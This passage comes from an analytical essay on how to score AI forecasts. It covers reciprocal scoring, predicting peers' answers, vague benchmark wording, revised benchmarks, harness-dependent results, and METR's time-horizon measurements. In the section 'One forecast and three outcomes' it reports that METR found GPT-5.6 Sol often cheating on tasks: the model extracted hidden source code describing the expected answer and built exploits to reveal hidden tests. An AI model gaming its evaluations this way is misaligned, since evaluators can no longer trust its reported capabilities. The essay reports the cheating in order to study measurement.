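Karger and colleagues reply that leading forecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions, so participants have little reason to expect a biased panel. In response to a similar worry about private information, they calculate that if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all fifty miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%. They propose judging the quality of written explanations and keeping panel membership anonymous to discourage laziness and collusion.

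The reply about calibration is less convincing for AI. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a much lower probability of winning an Olympiad gold medal than its experts did, and AI systems went on to win one. If the superforecasters had been the reference panel, reciprocal scoring would have given a better score to their less accurate forecast.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives the median errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's mean error, so lower is better.

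| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error across the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No incentive for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal group did as well as the group paid for accuracy on the main measure and slightly worse on the other measure (p = 0.03). The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring when the panel is good, but not how good a panel would be on questions decades ahead.

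In the second study, two teams of proven forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of thirteen policies, such as a mask mandate, would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Nobody could check those estimates directly because the policies were hypothetical, but the forecasters also predicted how many people would die without any new policy. Their pooled median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by late September. The two independent teams had ranked the policies similarly, yet they shared a large error in their forecasts of total deaths.

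Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of about 15% between what they reported and what they believed.

### Does predicting others indicate good judgment?

Researchers have also used intersubjective accuracy, the ability to predict other people's answers, as a sign of whose judgment to trust. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy where nobody can score the outcomes. In the XPT, the participants best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

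The link between low risk estimates and accurate guesses about other people's estimates could mean that better forecasters see less risk. It could also arise because people often start from their own opinion when they guess what others think. If the typical estimate is 2%, somebody who believes 1% will probably guess closer to it than somebody who believes 20%. Low estimates would then go with better guesses even if the high estimates were correct.

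Caviola and Saad asked participants to predict their peers' answers to two survey questions, and found no clear relationship between the accuracy of these predictions and the participants' own answers to the rest of the survey. Four of about fifty correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

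People who predicted their peers better tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, with correlations as strong as −0.37 between accuracy and the predicted number of years. Caviola and Saad think this may be a real pattern but advise caution. Three of the four significant correlations come from the same question about growth, asked for populations of different sizes, so they aren't independent evidence. They also point out that people may predict their peers well because they know who was likely to take part, rather than because they understand the subject.

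The survey also shows how reciprocal scoring could distort an answer. The AI research and policy experts gave a median 50% chance of digital minds by 2040, but on average they expected their group's median to be 32%. If Caviola and Saad had paid them for matching a panel of their peers, many would have had a reason to report a number closer to 32%, even though their own views hadn't changed.

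## Scoring forecasts whose target is vague or changes

An AI forecast can reach its date without anyone being able to say whether it was right. There are four common reasons:

- The wording has several readings, so people who agree on the facts disagree on the answer.
- Somebody revises the measure after the forecast, for example by correcting a benchmark's problems.
- The result depends on test conditions that the question doesn't specify.
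- The target disappears because the organisation behind it drops it.

### Wording with several readings

Several rulings on the 2016 survey of AI researchers were disputed. One task was to write code for a sorting method such as quicksort, "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Levermore ruled that models such as OpenAI's Codex could do this. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disagreed, because Codex had learned from public code that includes quicksort. Levermore replied that "given" must refer to what the system receives with the task, since otherwise the wording would have been "trained only on". More facts about Codex would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what "given" means.

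The two also disagreed at first about a task that involved sorting very long lists and seemed, as worded, to require a particular kind of neural network. Stein-Perlman later accepted Levermore's ruling, but still thought language models shouldn't count for either task.

A third milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would receive high marks. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts it as achieved in 2023. Levermore had found only weak results, including two history essays that a teacher gave at most 9 out of 20, and ruled that the milestone had not been met. He later agreed that essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot were good enough, but Bing had come out after his cut-off date. Counting those essays would have raised the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

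Alexander calls this kind of grading "hard and subjective", and inconsistencies in his own tables support this. One table lists speech transcription and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved, while two others list both as not achieved.

Forecasters can also read a question differently from the judges. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the median date for an AI system good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. All three judges thought a program had reached that level in 2019. Alexander doubts that respondents were simply confused by a milestone that had already been passed, because they also expected to wait four to ten years for five milestones that ChatGPT met three months later. But they may have had a stricter standard in mind for all of these tasks, in which case some of the error comes from the wording.

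In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave about a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI systems could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August they had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with formally verified proofs, and she announced that the milestone had been reached. Several people objected that the systems couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she calls the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Her forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the milestone counts as reached and 0.04 if it doesn't. The 2016 survey's question covered proving theorems as difficult as those in top journals, but not writing the papers.

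A long definition doesn't always help. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. Its growth between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power, using the older algorithms, to match the newer model. For example, doubling both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms quadruples effective compute.

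This only works if people can tell when two models perform equally well. Researchers have often used accuracy at predicting text, but that doesn't reflect the later training that produces reasoning models. The pilot therefore referred to an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Participants' explanations suggest that some still read the question differently, which may account for part of the gap between the experts' median forecast of 20% and the superforecasters' 8%.

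Measuring an acceleration afterwards is also difficult. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR got 1.9 from Anthropic's benchmark index, partly because it included unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

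Changing the definition of human-level AI can shift forecasts by decades. In 2016, Grace asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. She regarded these as two versions of the same question.

Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a system that can pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system that can give expert-level answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. In July 2026, Metaculus' forecast was August 2028 for the easier system and October 2032 for the harder one. If both dates prove correct, a forecast of "AGI in 2030" will have been too late by the easier definition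 and too early by the harder one.

### Measures revised after the forecast

In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so earlier forecasts of its end-of-2026 scores now applied to a different test.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems and the answer key is wrong for ten of them. A system solves 30 problems correctly, including six of those ten, so it scores 24 out of 50, or 48%. With a corrected key, it scores 60%. A forecast of 54% is six points too high under the original key and six too low under the corrected one.

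SWE-bench Verified had similar faults. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In its review of the 2025 AI Digest survey, Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were keeping scores from rising above about 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10%.

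The best system at the end of 2025 solved 80.9% of the problems, or about 404. Without the 82 flawed ones, its score would be 97% if it had solved none of them and 77% if it had solved them all. The true figure is probably nearer the top, since OpenAI had picked problems that models tended to fail. The survey's median forecast of 88%, which was 7 points too high on the published benchmark, could therefore have been up to 9 points too low on a corrected one. (OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which removing the flawed tests would not fix.)

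The recorded outcome can change even after forecasts have been scored. The survey's organisers first recorded the best OSWorld score as 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The benchmark also changed during the year, when a major update in July altered most of its tasks. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data.

METR has changed its time horizon measure three times since introducing it in March 2025. It enlarged the task set in January 2026. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or more than a month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In November METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and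 colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In January, Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long.

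### Results that depend on test conditions

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The scores differed because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

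The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, but a question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" would allow either score. A forecast of 80% would be 17 points too high or 20 points too low, depending on which one was used. Someone interested in what a company can achieve with its own software might reasonably prefer the higher score.

A benchmark score also depends on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured about 18.7%. The AI Digest survey page listed OpenAI's result, as 24%, for the new starting point, but the organisers used Epoch AI's measurements for the outcome, 40.7%. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose 22 points from o3's level. A forecaster who predicted this rise exactly and added it to the listed 24% would have said 46% and missed by 5 points.

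### Targets that disappear

The same survey asked about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 document under which the company rated its models' risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. Participants estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI removed one of the four areas, persuasion, so the organisers had no answer to the persuasion question.

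The ratings rose in the other three areas. The median forecasts had been 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. Their mean Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% each time. The median forecast for persuasion was 40%. If OpenAI had kept the category and its rating had not risen, the mean would have been 0.233, better than the 50% baseline. If the rating had risen, the mean would have been 0.283. With so few questions, whether the forecasters appear to have had any skill depends on the one missing answer.

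A measure can also stay in use but omit the systems that matter most. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record. METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in, and in September 2026 the page had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The strongest systems are also the hardest to measure, so the longest published horizon may be shorter than the longest that exists.

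### One forecast and three outcomes

METR (2026) obtained three very different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

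Suppose somebody had forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for this model. Horizons grow by multiplication, so a natural error is

error in doublings = log₂(outcome / forecast).

| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Error of the 24-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.1 doublings too high |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.6 doublings too low |
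| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not stated | at least 3.5 doublings too low |

If horizons double every four months, the forecast was about four months ahead of events, six months behind or at least fourteen months behind, depending on which of the three values is used. This example is illustrative and does not score any actual forecast. METR considers none of the three values robust, and Cotra's forecast of 24 hours referred to the longest horizon reported for any model by the end of the year.

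How METR counts cheating attempts can also change which of two forecasters scores better. A rival forecast of 12 hours would miss by only 0.1 doublings under METR's standard rule, but by 2.6 if METR discarded those attempts. It is closer than the 24-hour forecast only if the true horizon is below 17 hours. Even under the standard rule, the interval of 5 to 40 hours extends well to both sides of 17, so it is uncertain which forecast is closer.

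Even when models don't cheat, the estimates depend on the analysis. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but 7 hours 11 minutes with only METR's private tasks. In another check, METR's analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too flat and pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for this model as 5 to 66 hours.

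Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast that is off by one doubling misjudges capability less in the first range than in the second.

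### When the outcome is "at least 16 hours"

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until November. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview was therefore only "at least 16 hours", as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

The outcome was known only to be at least 16 hours, so a forecast of 8 hours was at least one doubling too low. A forecast of 24 hours can't be scored, since it may have been right, slightly too high or far too low. Treating the outcome as exactly 16 hours would penalise high forecasts that may have been correct.

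A forecast in the form of a distribution is easier to score. The analyst can take the probability that it gave to 16 hours or more and use the logarithmic score. The CRPS also works if the analyst stops the calculation at the limit, as with events that may never happen. Below 16 hours the actual outcome contributes nothing to the formula, which leaves

CRPS up to the limit = ∫ F(u)² du, for u up to log₂ 16,

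where u is the logarithm of the horizon. A forecaster who spread probability evenly, on this scale, between 8 and 32 hours scores 0.08 doublings. One who spread it evenly between 4 and 16 hours scores 0.67. Both methods are fair if the limit is the same for everyone and was fixed in advance, but neither can distinguish a good forecast of 20 hours from a wild one of 2,000.

### How a faulty target changes the scores

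Random error in the outcome makes forecasters look less skilful. If the measurement error has variance v and is unrelated to the forecasts, it adds v to the mean squared error of both the forecaster (a) and the baseline (b). The skill score becomes

1 − (a + v) / (b + v),

which is closer to zero than 1 − a/b. Suppose a forecaster typically misses by half a doubling and the baseline by a whole one, so the true skill score is 0.75. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.26 and reduces the measured skill score to 0.60. An interval as wide as the one from 5 to 40 hours reduces it to 0.47. The difference between the two squared errors is safer to use, since such noise leaves it unchanged on average, as Hoga and Dimitriadis proved.

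Averaging over many questions doesn't remove an error they share. METR's analyst suspects that the human working times for the longest tasks are too high, and by one rough estimate, correcting this would lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%. Every forecaster whose predictions seemed too low would then have been less wrong than their scores imply.

Wrong rulings on yes/no questions make good forecasters look overconfident. If one ruling in ten is wrong at random, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance will appear to happen only 82% of the time. Discrimination, measured with the Brier score, falls by 36%.

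Analysts often drop questions whose outcomes are disputed, but these may differ from the rest. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of a hundred milestones, and AI systems reach sixty of them. If judges can't agree about ten of the successes and twenty of the failures, the remaining questions show 50 successes out of 70, or 71%, and the forecaster looks too cautious. Failures may well be disputed more often, because one working system proves that a task is possible, while it is hard to prove that no system can do it.

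All of this affects long-range forecasts more, because the measure has longer to change. Suppose the forecaster's and the baseline's true squared errors are 0.25 and 1 at every horizon, the measure has a 20% chance of changing each year, and a change adds 1 to both squared errors on average.

| Years ahead | Chance that the measure has changed | Measured skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.63 |
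| 3 | 49% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.40 |

The true skill score is 0.75 throughout, so the whole decline comes from the target. In practice, a baseline's error usually also grows with the horizon, which makes the effect smaller. An analyst can look for this effect by separately scoring the questions whose measure stayed the same, although measures that last for years may also be easier to predict.

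### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to write a detailed rule before anyone forecasts. For a time-horizon question, the rule would name the evaluator, the version of the task set, the treatment of cheating and a fallback in case METR stops publishing. Under such a rule, forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been scored against 11.3 hours. But a rule can't make that number accurate, and one that ties a forecast for 2030 to today's tasks may produce only "at least 16 hours". Testing some of the same models on the old and new versions of the task set is better, because an analyst can then convert results between them.

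The wording of a forecast also has to stay fixed. In January, Cotra predicted that AI systems would probably not match "a top player" at the game Slay the Spire 2, according to the version of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Her August review quotes the prediction as specifying a top player who has practised for 50 hours, which is a lower bar. The change didn't affect the result in this case, because she judged that AI systems hadn't reached the lower bar either.

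Some questions need judges, preferably several people who rule separately and did not make the forecasts. If each of three judges has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. Voting helps much less when judges share a misreading. Cotra delegated much of her grading to two AI models, which gave different answers on whether AI systems could organise a child's birthday party. One answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other was that it hadn't happened. Cotra called the outcome unclear.

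When a dispute remains, the analyst can score the forecast under every reading. If one forecaster is ahead under all of them, the dispute doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, the data are not enough to rank them. The analyst can also take a weighted average of the scores. If a panel thinks there is a 70% chance that the mathematics milestone has been met, Cotra's 20% forecast scores 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.46. Because the weights are a judgment, the analyst should also publish the separate scores.

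### Precise questions can miss the point

The main objection to tighter wording is that it measures something narrower than what people care about. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. Cotra says she chose the tasks in her own predictions partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI systems. A record built only on precise questions could therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at work in general.

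The objection is a good reason to ask broader questions, but not to leave them vague. A forecast of "transformative AI" isn't very informative if each reader defines the term differently. Forecasters could answer both a precise question and a broader one on the same subject, with a named panel judging the broader one. If the same people do well on both, the precise question is a reasonable substitute for the broader one.

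A precise question can also rely on human judgment. For its November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. A forecaster could have predicted how many the researchers would consider useful. That forecast could then have been scored against the researchers' count, which Newsroom America reports was zero, without any debate about what "useful" means.
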